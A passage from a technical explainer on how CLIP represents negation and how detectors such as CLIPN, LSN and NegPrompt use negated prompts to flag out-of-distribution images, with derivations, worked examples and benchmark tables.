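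The 99% result shows that the encoder doesn't ignore "no". But the classifier only had to detect whether a sentence contained a negation, which it could do even if the encoder kept just an unordered list of words, including "no" and "without". The test doesn't show that the encoder connects "no" with the right noun, and it uses no images.

The noun affects a sentence's CLIP embedding much more than the negation does. *Not Just What's There* (2026) plots the embeddings for pairs such as "there is a woman" and its negation. The plain and negated sentences in each pair cluster together, well away from the other pairs.

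### A large shift that barely affects images

Alshehri and colleagues measured what "not" does to the final embedding, which is the one CLIP compares with images. Every embedding has length 1. Going from "X" to "not X" moved it by 0.31 on average, or 31% of its length. If $t_X$ and $t_{\neg X}$ are the two text embeddings, $\Delta_X = t_{\neg X} - t_X$ is the shift between them, and $v$ is the image's embedding, then

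$$v \cdot t_{\neg X} = v \cdot t_X + v \cdot \Delta_X$$

The negated prompt's score is therefore the plain prompt's score plus a correction, $v \cdot \Delta_X$. Images with X score higher on the plain prompt, so the correction reverses the ranking only if it is higher for images without X by more than that gap. On average, the correction was −0.017 for images with X and +0.008 for images without it, which is a difference in the right direction but of only 0.025.

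The next table adds these average corrections to the invented "cat" scores from the earlier example.

| Image | "cat" | Correction | "not cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a cat | 0.300 | −0.017 | 0.283 |
| Cat half hidden by a sofa | 0.250 | −0.017 | 0.233 |
| Tiger | 0.270 | +0.008 | 0.278 |
| Teapot | 0.180 | +0.008 | 0.188 |

The clear photo of a cat is still the best match for "not cat", and the teapot is still the worst.

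The correction is the same quantity as $\delta$, the difference that the simple detector in the previous section compares with zero. With these averages, that detector would classify all four images correctly, which is better than it would do with the constant bonus assumed there. But individual images vary too much for it to be reliable. When Alshehri and colleagues ranked images by the correction alone, an image without X ranked above one with X 70% of the time. The plain prompt scored 88% on the same kind of test, so subtracting the two scores discards most of CLIP's information about the object. Results would probably be worse on hard cases, such as a tiger when X is a cat, because most COCO photographs without a cat contain nothing that similar to one.

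A shift of 0.31 is large enough to reverse these rankings, since CLIP's image-text cosines mostly fall between 0.1 and 0.3. It has so little effect because most of it lies in directions along which images hardly differ. In a simplified example, one coordinate of the embedding space stands for dogs and another for negation, with "a dog" at (1, 0) and "no dog" at (0.95, 0.31), about 0.31 apart. A classifier can separate the two sentences perfectly using the second coordinate. But if all images have the same value on that coordinate, each image's score for "no dog" is 0.95 times its score for "a dog", plus a constant, so both prompts rank the images identically even though the model encodes the negation.

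CLIP isn't quite that extreme, but much of the shift is shared across nouns. The shifts for different nouns had an average cosine of 0.62, so roughly three-fifths of their squared length is shared. The shared part adds the same amount to an image's score for "not a cat" and "not a dog", so it can mark a sentence as negated but not identify what the sentence denies.

Another experiment by Alshehri and colleagues supports this. They isolated the part of each "not X" embedding that is perpendicular to the plain "X" embedding and used it to rank images. Images without X ranked above images with X 65% of the time. When they swapped these parts between nouns, for example by using the part from "not dog" to rank images by the absence of cats, the figure fell to 51%, about chance. CLIP therefore connects "not" with its noun to some extent, and only the part specific to that noun helps rank images.

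The wording also matters. The same measure was 65% for "not a X", 59% for "without a X" and 55% for "lacking a X". It was 53% for "no X", so the most common way of saying that something is absent gave almost no usable signal.

Stretching the perpendicular part gives the negation more weight, which raised the success rate for negated prompts from 12% to about 66%, close to the limit set by the information in that part. Stretching can't help with "neither A nor B", where the perpendicular part favoured the correct images only 17% of the time and scored highest when both things were present. This suggests that a single prompt such as "neither a cow nor a cat" would not work well as a replacement for a whole set of negation prompts.

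### Colours and shapes

CLIP has a similar problem matching colours to objects. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP a picture of two coloured objects and two captions, one with the colours swapped. On three sets of synthetic images, CLIP chose the right caption 50% to 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

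They then trained linear classifiers to read an object's colour or other attribute from a single embedding, testing only on combinations that the classifiers hadn't seen. The classifiers were right 95% to 99% of the time with image embeddings and at least 99% of the time with text embeddings. As a control, the researchers also trained encoders that recognised every attribute but didn't link it to an object. Classifiers using those embeddings still reached 66% for images and 85% for text. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that an embedding links attributes to objects than it seems, though CLIP did clearly better than the control.

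Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that the image and text embeddings both contain the information but that CLIP does not align it between them. A linear transformation of the text embeddings, trained on captions with swapped attributes, improved the matching without changing the encoders. Some of that improvement may come from memorisation. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues found that the accuracy of such methods fell steadily as testing moved from combinations seen in training to new ones.

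Koishigarina and colleagues did not study negation, which is probably harder to handle with a linear transformation. For colours, the transformation only has to align the picture and the caption, because both contain the same fact. For negation, it would have to keep the noun's contribution in "a dog" and reverse it in "not a dog". A linear transformation $W$ turns the negated embedding into $Wt_X + W\Delta_X$. The shared part of $\Delta_X$ contributes the same vector for every noun, so any reversal has to come from the noun-specific part, which is weak in CLIP.

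### Can one space contain both "cat" and "not cat"?

Kang and colleagues argue that the problem does not come only from training. They consider ideal encoders that can map each image and text to any vector of length 1, with CLIP comparing the vectors by cosine similarity. There are $M$ mutually exclusive concepts, and each concept $x$ has one typical image $\mathbf{i}(x)$ and one text $\mathbf{t}(x)$. An image must match its own concept's text better than any other concept's: $\mathbf{i}(x)\cdot\mathbf{t}(x) > \mathbf{i}(x)\cdot\mathbf{t}(y)$ for $y \neq x$. They add three conditions for negation.

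| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Any other text is more similar to "not cat" than "cat" is | $\mathbf{t}(\neg x)\cdot\mathbf{t}(y) > \mathbf{t}(\neg x)\cdot\mathbf{t}(x)$ |
| Another text, such as "cow", matches a picture of a cat better than "not cat" does | $\mathbf{t}(y)\cdot\mathbf{i}(x) > \mathbf{t}(\neg x)\cdot\mathbf{i}(x)$ |
| "Not cat" and "not cow" are more similar than "cat" and "cow" | $\mathbf{t}(\neg x)\cdot\mathbf{t}(\neg y) > \mathbf{t}(x)\cdot\mathbf{t}(y)$ |

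The last condition reflects how much the texts overlap in meaning. No concept is both a cat and a cow, while all but two of the $M$ concepts are neither.

The proof starts by spreading the concepts out evenly, so that every pair has the same cosine, $-1/(M-1)$, and all the vectors add up to zero. For cow, cat and fish, this gives three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5 between any two. Kang and colleagues then look for the vector that best represents "not $x$", meaning the one that matches images of everything else as well as possible and images of $x$ as badly as possible:

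$$\mathbf{t}(\neg x) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{t}} \Big[\sum_{v \neq x} \mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{i}(v) - \mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{i}(x)\Big] = \arg\max_{\mathbf{t}}\; \mathbf{t}\cdot\Big[\sum_{v} \mathbf{i}(v) - 2\,\mathbf{i}(x)\Big]$$

The sum over all concepts is zero, which leaves $-2\,\mathbf{i}(x)$. The best vector is therefore $-\mathbf{i}(x)$, the opposite of the image vector. The proof also gives a concept's image and text the same position, so "not cat" is the exact opposite of "cat". Reversing two vectors doesn't change the angle between them, so "not cat" and "not cow" have the same cosine as "cat" and "cow". The last condition fails because it requires the negated pair to have a higher cosine.

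The calculation is correct, but it doesn't prove that the conditions are incompatible. It finds the best vector for one particular objective and shows that this vector breaks the last condition. The conditions are only inequalities, and other vectors can satisfy them. For example, give each concept its own direction $\mathbf{e}_x$, with all of these perpendicular to one another, and add one more perpendicular direction $\mathbf{u}$ that all images share. Then let

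$$\mathbf{i}(x) = \frac{\mathbf{e}_x + \mathbf{u}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \mathbf{t}(x) = \mathbf{e}_x, \qquad \mathbf{t}(\neg x) = \frac{\mathbf{u} - 2\mathbf{e}_x}{\sqrt{5}}$$

"Not cat" now in effect means "a picture of anything, minus cat". The next table compares the two arrangements, using the three-concept version of the proof.

| Pair | Arrangement in the proof | Arrangement with a shared direction |
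|---|---|---|
| "cat" and "not cat" | −1.00 | −0.89 |
| "cow" and "not cat" | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| "cat" and "cow" | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| "not cat" and "not cow" | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| cat picture and "cat" | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| cat picture and "cow" | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| cat picture and "not cat" | −1.00 | −0.32 |
| cow picture and "cat" | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| cow picture and "not cat" | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The arrangement with a shared direction meets the basic requirement and all three conditions. The numbers stay the same however many concepts there are, and CLIP's 512 dimensions can fit 511 concepts. So cosine similarity doesn't rule out negation as Kang and colleagues define it. The example doesn't show whether training would ever produce such an arrangement.

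### A stricter standard of logic

Kang and colleagues chose fairly weak conditions on purpose. Strictly speaking, "not a cat" is true of every picture without a cat, so it ought to match all of them almost perfectly. Brody (2023), in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning*, considers a model that meets this kind of standard. Write $\alpha(i,d)$ for the cosine between image $i$ and description $d$. Brody calls a model complete if it satisfies four conditions:

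- if a basic description $d$ is true of $i$, then $\alpha(i,d) = 1$;
- if "not $d$" is true of $i$, then $\alpha(i,d) = -1$;
- if "$d$ or $e$" is true of $i$, then $\alpha(i, d \text{ or } e) = 1$;
- if "$d$ and $e$" is true of $i$, then $\alpha(i, d \text{ and } e) = 1$.

Proposition 8 states that no model of CLIP's kind can be complete. It assumes that every image has some true and some false descriptions, and that every description is true of some images and false of others.

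Two vectors with a cosine of 1 point in the same direction. "A cat or a dog" is true of both a cat picture and a dog picture, so both pictures must point in the same direction as that sentence, and therefore as each other. "A cat" is true of the cat picture, so it must point that way too. But "a cat" is false of the dog picture, so it must also point in the opposite direction, which is impossible.

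With three exclusive classes, the contradiction arises even without "or". A dog picture and a cow picture would both have to point directly away from "a cat", so they would point in the same direction. "A dog" would then match the cow picture perfectly.

Unlike the argument by Kang and colleagues, this proof is sound, but it depends on cosines of exactly 1 and −1. CLIP's cosines are far from these values and don't need to be close, because classification depends only on which score is higher. Brody leaves open whether a model could meet a relaxed standard, such as a cosine of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ for true descriptions. Brody's definition of when a basic description counts as true is also much weaker. It only requires the image to match "a cat" better than "not a cat", and Proposition 8 doesn't show that this comparison must fail.

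### What a detector needs

A detector that compares "cat" with "not cat" relies on the same comparison. When "cat" is the best-matching class, the detector needs two inequalities to hold:

$$\mathbf{i}(x)\cdot\mathbf{t}(x) > \mathbf{i}(x)\cdot\mathbf{t}(\neg x) \quad\text{for images of } x$$

$$\mathbf{i}(v)\cdot\mathbf{t}(\neg x) > \mathbf{i}(v)\cdot\mathbf{t}(x) \quad\text{for images } v \text{ of anything else}$$

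A detector that uses only the score for "not cat" needs a different condition, that cat pictures score lower than other pictures: $\mathbf{i}(x)\cdot\mathbf{t}(\neg x) < \mathbf{i}(v)\cdot\mathbf{t}(\neg x)$. Neither detector compares one text with another, so how close "not cat" lies to "not cow" doesn't affect either one. A detector therefore doesn't need the condition that fails in the proof by Kang and colleagues. Both arrangements in the table above, including the one from that proof, satisfy all the inequalities that a detector needs. A detector also doesn't need Brody's exact values, or any prompts containing "and" or "or".

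The impossibility results show that a CLIP-like model can't represent logic perfectly through its cosine similarities, but a vector for "not cat" could still help to reject images.

Alshehri and colleagues also attribute CLIP's logical failures more to its use of a single similarity score than to its encoders. That is plausible for queries that combine several things, where the score behaves like an average, but less convincing for a single negation. Multiplying the embedding of "a dog" by −1 reverses the ranking, and images without a dog then rank higher 88% of the time. CLIP's space therefore already contains a vector that ranks images well for "no dog", but the text encoder maps the phrase elsewhere.

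Reversing the vector would do very little for OOD detection, however, because it ranks images by how poorly they match "a dog", and the plain prompt already provides that information. A tiger that CLIP scores highly for "cat" would get a low score for the reversed "cat" and pass as a cat, just as it does with MaxLogit. The arrangement with a shared direction has the same weakness, since its "not cat" scores depend only on how strongly each image resembles a cat. To reject the tiger, a "not cat" vector has to respond to features that separate tigers from cats and that the plain prompt gives too little weight. Such a vector can exist in CLIP's embedding space, but a detector has to get it from training because CLIP's text encoder doesn't produce it from the word "not".

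## How does CLIPN train a second text encoder to say no?

CLIPN rejects an image when "not a photo of a cat" matches it better than "a photo of a cat", much like the simple detector that fails with unmodified CLIP. But CLIPN gets the vector for the negated prompt from a second text encoder, which Wang and colleagues (2023) added to CLIP and trained on captions they had turned into negations.

### Two frozen encoders and a trained copy

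CLIPN starts as an ordinary CLIP model. Wang and colleagues freeze its image and text encoders, then train a copy of the text encoder, which they call the "no" text encoder. Positive prompts go to the original text encoder and negated ones to the copy. Because the original encoders don't change, the system recognises the known classes exactly as well as before.

Wang and colleagues trained CLIPN on CC3M, a public collection of about three million captioned images from the web. They trained for ten epochs in batches of 2,048, or roughly 15,000 updates, on four consumer graphics cards. The CLIP models they started from were trained on LAION-2B, which has about two billion image-text pairs, so the extra data is small by comparison. The training doesn't depend on any particular class list, so the same trained model works for cows, cats and fish or for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and the user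 supplies only the class names.

Web captions rarely contain a useful negation, so CLIPN adds negations to existing captions. One version inserts each caption into a randomly chosen handwritten phrase, such as "a photo without ..." or "a photo not containing ...", so that "a dog on the grass" becomes "a photo without a dog on the grass". Another version keeps the caption but replaces the negating words with 16 trainable vectors, much as CoOp replaces "a photo of a". The learned vectors gave better results on most of the usual OOD sets, and all the CLIPN results below use them.

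### Which images a negated caption fits

Training also requires knowing which images each negated caption is true of. Wang and colleagues use a rule that needs no labelling. A negated caption is wrong for the image its caption came from and right for every other image in the batch:

$$m_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i = j \\ 1 & \text{if } i \neq j \end{cases}$$

Here $i$ numbers the images, $j$ numbers the negated captions, and 1 means that the caption is right for the image. In a batch of three, the rule gives these answers:

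| Image | "without a dog on the grass" | "without a red car" | "without a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on the grass | wrong | right | right |
| Red car | right | wrong | right |
| Bowl of soup | right | right | wrong |

This removes one of the obstacles described in the previous section, because in CLIP's own training each of these captions would count as a mismatch for the other two images.

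The rule makes mistakes when a batch contains two similar images. For example, if both show dogs on grass, it treats "a photo without a dog on the grass" as correct for one of them. These mistakes should do little harm, because most captions are specific and each image-caption pair has only a tiny weight in the loss.

### A choice between a caption and its negation

For image $i$ and caption $j$, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine between the image and the plain caption, using the original text encoder. Let $s^{\text{no}}_{ij}$ be the cosine between the image and the negated caption, using the "no" text encoder. CLIPN turns the two into a probability that the negated version is the better match:

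$$p^{\text{no}}_{ij} = \frac{e^{s^{\text{no}}_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ij}/\tau} + e^{s^{\text{no}}_{ij}/\tau}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta_{ij}/\tau}}, \qquad \delta_{ij} = s^{\text{no}}_{ij} - s_{ij}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is trainable. The second form shows that $p^{\text{no}}$ depends only on $\delta$, the difference that the simple detector compares with zero. It exceeds 0.5 exactly when $\delta$ is positive. In the first section's example of a successful negation prompt, $\delta$ is 0.02 for the tiger and −0.04 for the half-hidden cat. With $\tau$ at 0.01, $p^{\text{no}}$ is 0.88 for the tiger and 0.02 for the cat.

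This softmax has only two options, and both mention the same things. The model therefore can't use the nouns to tell which one matches the image, although in CLIP's own training the nouns are nearly always enough.

The first training loss, which Wang and colleagues call the image-text binary-opposite loss (ITBO), applies the pairing rule to these probabilities. For a batch of $N$ images it is

$$L_{\text{ITBO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 - p^{\text{no}}_{ii}\right) \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j \neq i} \log p^{\text{no}}_{ij}$$

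The first term is small when the negated captions match their own images poorly, and the second is small when they match the other images well. Each term is an average, so in a batch of 2,048, the 2,048 pairs of a negated caption and its own image count as much in total as the 4.2 million pairs of a negated caption and another image.

An encoder that ignored the negation would give both versions of a caption the same score, so every $p^{\text{no}}$ would be 0.5 and the loss would be 2 log 2, or about 1.39. Adding a constant bonus to the score of negated text, as unmodified CLIP seems to do, raises the loss. For example, when $\tau$ is 0.01, a bonus of 0.02 puts every $p^{\text{no}}$ at 0.88 and the loss at 2.25. To get below 1.39, the encoder has to make $\delta$ higher, on average, for images that the caption doesn't describe than for the one it does. In CLIP's own training, ignoring "not"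 adds only about 0.00004 to the loss, by the rough estimate in the previous section.

ITBO provides much less training on hard cases. For a caption about a cat, most of the other 2,047 images show unrelated things such as kitchens and cars. If one of them shows a tiger, it makes up only 1/2,047 of that caption's share of the second term. The encoder can therefore reach a low loss by learning to separate cats from kitchens, without learning much about how cats differ from tigers.

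### Pushing the two texts apart

The second loss, the text semantic-opposite loss (TSO), involves no images. It pushes each caption's embedding $\mathbf{g}_i$ and the embedding of its negation $\mathbf{g}^{\text{no}}_i$ away from each other:

$$L_{\text{TSO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(2 - \lVert \mathbf{g}_i - \mathbf{g}^{\text{no}}_i \rVert\right)$$

Both embeddings have length 1, so the distance between them ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 2, when they point in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues intend the loss to be zero when every pair is opposite, but their printed formula has the 2 outside the sum, which would give almost −2. The error doesn't affect training, because the two versions differ only by a constant.

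Alshehri and colleagues found that adding "not" to a prompt moves its embedding by about 0.31 in unmodified CLIP, so the TSO loss would start at around 1.7. Training minimises the unweighted sum of the two losses.

The TSO loss reaches zero only when a negated caption's embedding is the exact opposite of the plain caption's, and that would make the ITBO loss large. The negated caption's cosine with every image would be the plain caption's cosine with the sign reversed. CLIP's cosines are mostly positive even for unrelated images. If an unrelated image had a cosine of 0.1 with the plain caption, it would have a cosine of −0.1 with the negated one, and $p^{\text{no}}$ would be close to 0 when it should be close to 1. With $\tau$ at 0.01, that pair's ITBO loss would be about 20.

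Exact opposites would also add nothing to detection, because a reversed vector ranks images in the same order as MaxLogit. The two losses can still work together, because the embeddings can be nearly opposite. With the shared direction from the previous section, "cat" and "not cat" are 1.95 apart, so TSO is about 0.05, and a picture of a cow still matches "not cat" better than "cat".

### Two decision rules

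At test time, CLIPN uses class names instead of captions. It embeds each name in a set of positive templates and adds up the results, then does the same with the negated versions of the templates. For each class $j$, an image then has the usual class probability $p_j$, from a softmax over all $K$ positive prompts, and $p^{\text{no}}_j$, from the two-way comparison for that class alone.

Wang and colleagues offer two rules for combining them. The competing-to-win rule finds the class $c$ with the highest $p_j$ and accepts the image if

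$$1 - p^{\text{no}}_c \geq p^{\text{no}}_c$$

This is the simple detector again, with a trained encoder providing the negated prompt.

The agreeing-to-differ rule uses all the classes. It multiplies each class probability by $1 - p^{\text{no}}_j$ and gives what is left over to an additional "unknown" class:

$$p_{\text{unknown}} = 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \left(1 - p^{\text{no}}_j\right) p_j$$

It accepts the image if $p_{\text{unknown}}$ is no higher than the largest $p_j$.

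The next table applies both rules to two invented images, each with class probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for cow and 0.1 for fish.

| | Tiger | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| $p^{\text{no}}$ for cat, cow, fish | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.95 |
| Competing-to-win: $1 - p^{\text{no}}$ for "cat" | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Decision | reject | accept |
| Remaining class probabilities | 0.12, 0.03, 0.005 | 0.54, 0.03, 0.005 |
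| Agreeing-to-differ: $p_{\text{unknown}}$ | 0.845 | 0.425 |
| Decision | reject | accept |

MCM's formula takes the largest class probability, which is 0.6 for both images, so only the negated prompt for "cat" distinguishes them. At MCM's own temperature, both scores would change, but they would still be equal.

The two rules can disagree when several classes are similar. Suppose a photograph shows a malamute, and CLIP assigns probabilities of 0.48 to "husky", 0.47 to "malamute" and 0.05 to a third class. If the values of $p^{\text{no}}$ are 0.6, 0.05 and 0.9, the negated prompts are right about all three classes. But the competing-to-win rule checks only "husky" and rejects the image. Agreeing-to-differ accepts it because the unknown class gets a probability of 0.36, which is less than the 0.48 for "husky". Wang and colleagues introduced the second rule for this kind of case.

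This rule also has a weakness, because it can reject an image when similar classes split the probability. If five similar breeds each have a class probability of 0.2 and a $p^{\text{no}}$ of 0.25, each two-way comparison favours the positive prompt. But the unknown class gets 0.25, more than any single breed, so the rule rejects the image. Hendrycks and colleagues made the same objection to the softmax.

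As printed, the rule also compares $p_{\text{unknown}}$ with the original class probabilities rather than the reduced ones, which can change the decision. If $p^{\text{no}}$ for "cat" were 0.3 in the table, the unknown class would get 0.545. The printed rule would accept the image because 0.545 is less than the original 0.6, but a comparison with the reduced 0.42 would reject it.

Neither rule needs a threshold, which Wang and colleagues present as an advantage. But AUROC and FPR95 require a score that can rank images, so the researchers use $1 - p^{\text{no}}_c$ for the first rule and $1 - p_{\text{unknown}}$ for the second. The second score is the average of $1 - p^{\text{no}}_j$ over the classes, weighted by their probabilities. The benchmark results therefore measure how well the scores separate ID from OOD images, not how often the threshold-free decisions are right.

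### What it costs

Training CLIPN takes less time and memory than training CLIP itself. It runs three networks forward instead of two, but only the "no" text encoder needs the backward pass that computes updates. Wang and colleagues measured the cost per update:

| Image encoder and batch size | Training CLIP | Training CLIPN |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 16 images | 0.22 s, 5.9 GB | 0.14 s, 4.2 GB |
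| ViT-L/14, 16 images | 0.58 s, 18.9 GB | 0.24 s, 6.6 GB |
| ViT-L/14, 64 images | more than the card's 24 GB | 0.49 s, 8.3 GB |

Someone choosing a detector would be more likely to compare CLIPN with MCM or MaxLogit, which need no training. CLIPN adds very little computation at inference. The system encodes the negated prompts once for each class list and stores the results. For ImageNet-1K, that adds 1,000 vectors of 512 numbers. Comparing 16 images with these vectors takes 0.016 billion operations, while encoding the images takes 141 billion.

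### Results on ImageNet-1K

Wang and colleagues tested CLIPN on the usual four OOD sets, using CLIP ViT-B/16 and ImageNet-1K as the known classes. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, in percent.

| OOD set | MCM | CLIPN, competing-to-win | CLIPN, agreeing-to-differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 94.61 / 30.91 | 90.88 / 28.58 | 95.27 / 23.94 |
| SUN | 92.57 / 37.59 | 89.38 / 31.64 | 93.93 / 26.17 |
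| Textures | 86.11 / 57.77 | 78.28 / 56.59 | 90.93 / 40.83 |
| Places | 89.77 / 44.69 | 86.85 / 37.55 | 92.28 / 33.45 |
| Average | 90.76 / 42.74 | 86.35 / 38.59 | 93.10 / 31.10 |

With agreeing-to-differ, CLIPN beat MCM on all four sets, with an FPR95 11.64 points lower on average, although the two used CLIP models with different training data. The paper's abstract in the conference proceedings gives smaller margins over the best competitor, 1.1 points of AUROC and 7.37 of FPR95. These were strong results for 2023, but *TINS* reported an AUROC of 98.51% and an FPR95 of 6.72% on the same sets in 2026. Its method used sample images of the known classes and learned from the test images as they arrived.

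The competing-to-win rule's FPR95 is four points better than MCM's, but its AUROC is four points worse. This is possible only if the rule does worse than MCM at thresholds stricter than the one for FPR95, so some OOD images must score higher than many ID images. The likely reason is that the score depends entirely on one two-way comparison. If the "no" text encoder gets the best-matching class badly wrong, nothing else in the score can correct it.

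Agreeing-to-differ also outperformed competing-to-win on the smaller ViT-B/32 model, with an AUROC of 90.53% versus 80.23% and an FPR95 of 40.07% versus 52.00%. MaxLogit had an AUROC of 85.59% and an FPR95 of 63.32%. Wang and colleagues give no MCM result for this model.

Results also vary between training runs. xmed-lab, the research group's code page, lists three runs with ViT-B/16. With agreeing-to-differ, their average FPR95 over the four sets was 32.8%, 26.0% and 29.6%. On Textures alone, it ranged from 34.7% to 45.1%. A difference of a few points between CLIPN and another detector could therefore be due to this variation. The three runs average 93.45% AUROC and 29.46% FPR95, slightly better than the paper's figures. xmed-lab attributes the improvement to an extra "no" prompt in the released code.

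To find out what the second loss contributes, Wang and colleagues trained CLIPN with and without it. The table gives AUROC for agreeing-to-differ.

| Training loss | iNaturalist | SUN | Textures | Places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBO only | 93.08 | 91.61 | 89.52 | 89.83 | 91.01 |
| ITBO and TSO | 95.27 | 93.93 | 90.93 | 92.28 | 93.10 |

TSO adds about two points to CLIPN's average AUROC. Without it, the average is hardly better than MCM's 90.76%, so most of CLIPN's lead depends on pushing the two texts apart. The gain is probably real, because each CLIPN figure in the paper is an average of three runs, though it isn't much larger than the 1.7 points between the best and worst of the three runs on the code page.

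### Results on CIFAR

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of very small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Wang and colleagues first tested the ViT-B/32 model with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and three other collections as OOD sets. They did not include MCM in this comparison. The table includes ODIN, an older detector that slightly alters each image before scoring it, and again lists AUROC before FPR95.

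| OOD set | Maximum softmax probability | MaxLogit | ODIN | CLIPN, competing-to-win | CLIPN, agreeing-to-differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.83 / 80.02 | 85.20 / 57.58 | 69.38 / 91.57 | 85.44 / 49.84 | 88.06 / 47.99 |
| ImageNet_R | 85.09 / 58.42 | 78.79 / 83.72 | 87.30 / 48.65 | 82.72 / 65.79 | 87.09 / 60.07 |
| LSUN | 82.51 / 68.88 | 89.02 / 61.21 | 93.32 / 32.21 | 91.51 / 44.26 | 93.55 / 35.19 |
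| Average | 81.81 / 69.11 | 84.34 / 67.51 | 83.33 / 57.48 | 86.56 / 53.30 | 89.57 / 47.75 |

CLIPN has the best average because it does well on all three sets. ODIN has a lower FPR95 on two of them but fails almost completely on CIFAR-10.

A second test divides the classes of a single dataset into known and unknown groups, so that both groups contain the same kind of picture. Averaged over five such divisions, agreeing-to-differ reached an AUROC of 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and 82.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 85.6% and 74.8% for the maximum softmax probability with the same CLIP model. Wang and colleagues also compare CLIPN with ZOC, an earlier detector that Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*. ZOC generates names for things that might be in the image and uses them as alternatives to the known classes. Its AUROC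 was higher on CIFAR-10, at 93%, and about the same on CIFAR-100, at 82.1%. ZOC used a different CLIP model that also did better with the maximum softmax probability, so Wang and colleagues compare each detector's gain over its own baseline. CLIPN gained slightly less than ZOC on CIFAR-10 (4.5 points against 5) and more on CIFAR-100 (7.75 against 4).

The only test of the threshold-free decisions themselves used CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. Wang and colleagues counted the OOD images that each detector wrongly accepted:

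| Detector | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, threshold 0.5 | 666 |
| Maximum softmax probability, threshold 0.7 | 410 |
| Maximum softmax probability, threshold 0.9 | 171 |
| CLIPN, agreeing-to-differ | 45 |

They don't report how many CIFAR-10 images each detector wrongly rejected. Without that number, we can't tell whether the 45 is due to CLIPN separating the two datasets better or merely to its stricter rule. In the table, raising the softmax threshold alone cuts the count by three-quarters.

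The earlier test, with the two datasets swapped, is more informative because it reports FPR95, which fixes the share of accepted ID images at 95%. In that test, agreeing-to-differ accepted 48% of the OOD images, compared with 80% for the maximum softmax probability and 58% for MaxLogit.

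## How do LSN and NegPrompt learn negative prompts without retraining CLIP?

LSN ("Learn to Say No", by Nie and colleagues) and NegPrompt (by Li and colleagues) keep CLIP's text encoder and, like CoOp, learn new prompts for it from labelled photographs of the known classes. CLIPN, by contrast, has to train a second text encoder to get its negated prompts.

Neither LSN nor NegPrompt trains on OOD images. Each must therefore use only in-distribution classes, such as cats, cows and fish, to learn prompts that help reject an OOD image, such as one of a tiger. Both losses reward something weaker than their designers describe.

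### LSN's loss

LSN learns one positive prompt that all classes share and three negative prompts for each class. Nie and colleagues reason that a class name such as "cat" already contains most of what makes something a cat, while there are many ways of not being one. When they shared a negative prompt between all classes, it worked much worse. Each negative prompt has 16 trainable vectors followed by the class name, so ImageNet-1K needs 48,000 vectors, or about 25 million parameters.

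Let $\bar{s}_c$ be the cosine between an image and the negative prompt for class $c$. For an image of class $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{(1-\bar{s}_y)/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{(1-\bar{s}_c)/\tau}} = -\log \frac{e^{-\bar{s}_y/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{-\bar{s}_c/\tau}}$$

with $\tau$ at 0.05. It is an ordinary classification loss with the signs of the cosines reversed, so it is low when the image matches its own class's negative prompt worst. Suppose a photo of a cat has a cosine of 0.10 with "not cat" and 0.25 with both "not cow" and "not fish". The fraction is then 0.91 and the loss is about 0.09.

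Nie and colleagues want each negative prompt to match its own class poorly and all other classes well. However, the loss depends only on the differences between the cosines. Adding 0.2 to all three cosines in the example would leave the loss unchanged, even though the cat image would then have a cosine of 0.30 with "not cat".

The loss also doesn't require the negative prompts to encode anything new. If every negative prompt's embedding were the exact opposite of the positive prompt's, $-\bar{s}_c$ would equal $s_c$ and the formula would become CoOp's classification loss. The negative prompts would then do as well on this task as the positive prompts do on theirs, but they would contain no additional information about tigers.

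A second term makes the three negative prompts of each class differ from one another. If $\mathbf{t}_{c,i}$ is the embedding of the $i$-th negative prompt for class $c$, the term is

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{c}\sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(\mathbf{t}_{c,i}, \mathbf{t}_{c,j})\right|$$

This term reaches zero when the three embeddings are perpendicular, so at most one of them can be the opposite of the positive prompt. Nie and colleagues add it to the main loss with a weight of 0.1. Their formulas for the loss and the score include only one negative prompt per class, and the paper doesn't explain how it combines the three.

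### LSN's score

At test time, LSN applies one softmax to the positive prompts and another to the negative prompts. Its score is the largest positive probability minus the smallest negative one:

$$S_{\text{LSN}} = \max_c \frac{e^{s_c/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}} - \min_c \frac{e^{\bar{s}_c/\bar{\tau}}}{\sum_j e^{\bar{s}_j/\bar{\tau}}}$$

An image of a known class should match one positive prompt well and one negative prompt badly, which gives a high score. The probabilities in the next table are invented, and the positive ones are the same for all three images.

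| Image | Positive: cat, cow, fish | Negative: cat, cow, fish | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Tiger | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Image with conflicting results | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.45 | 0.55 |

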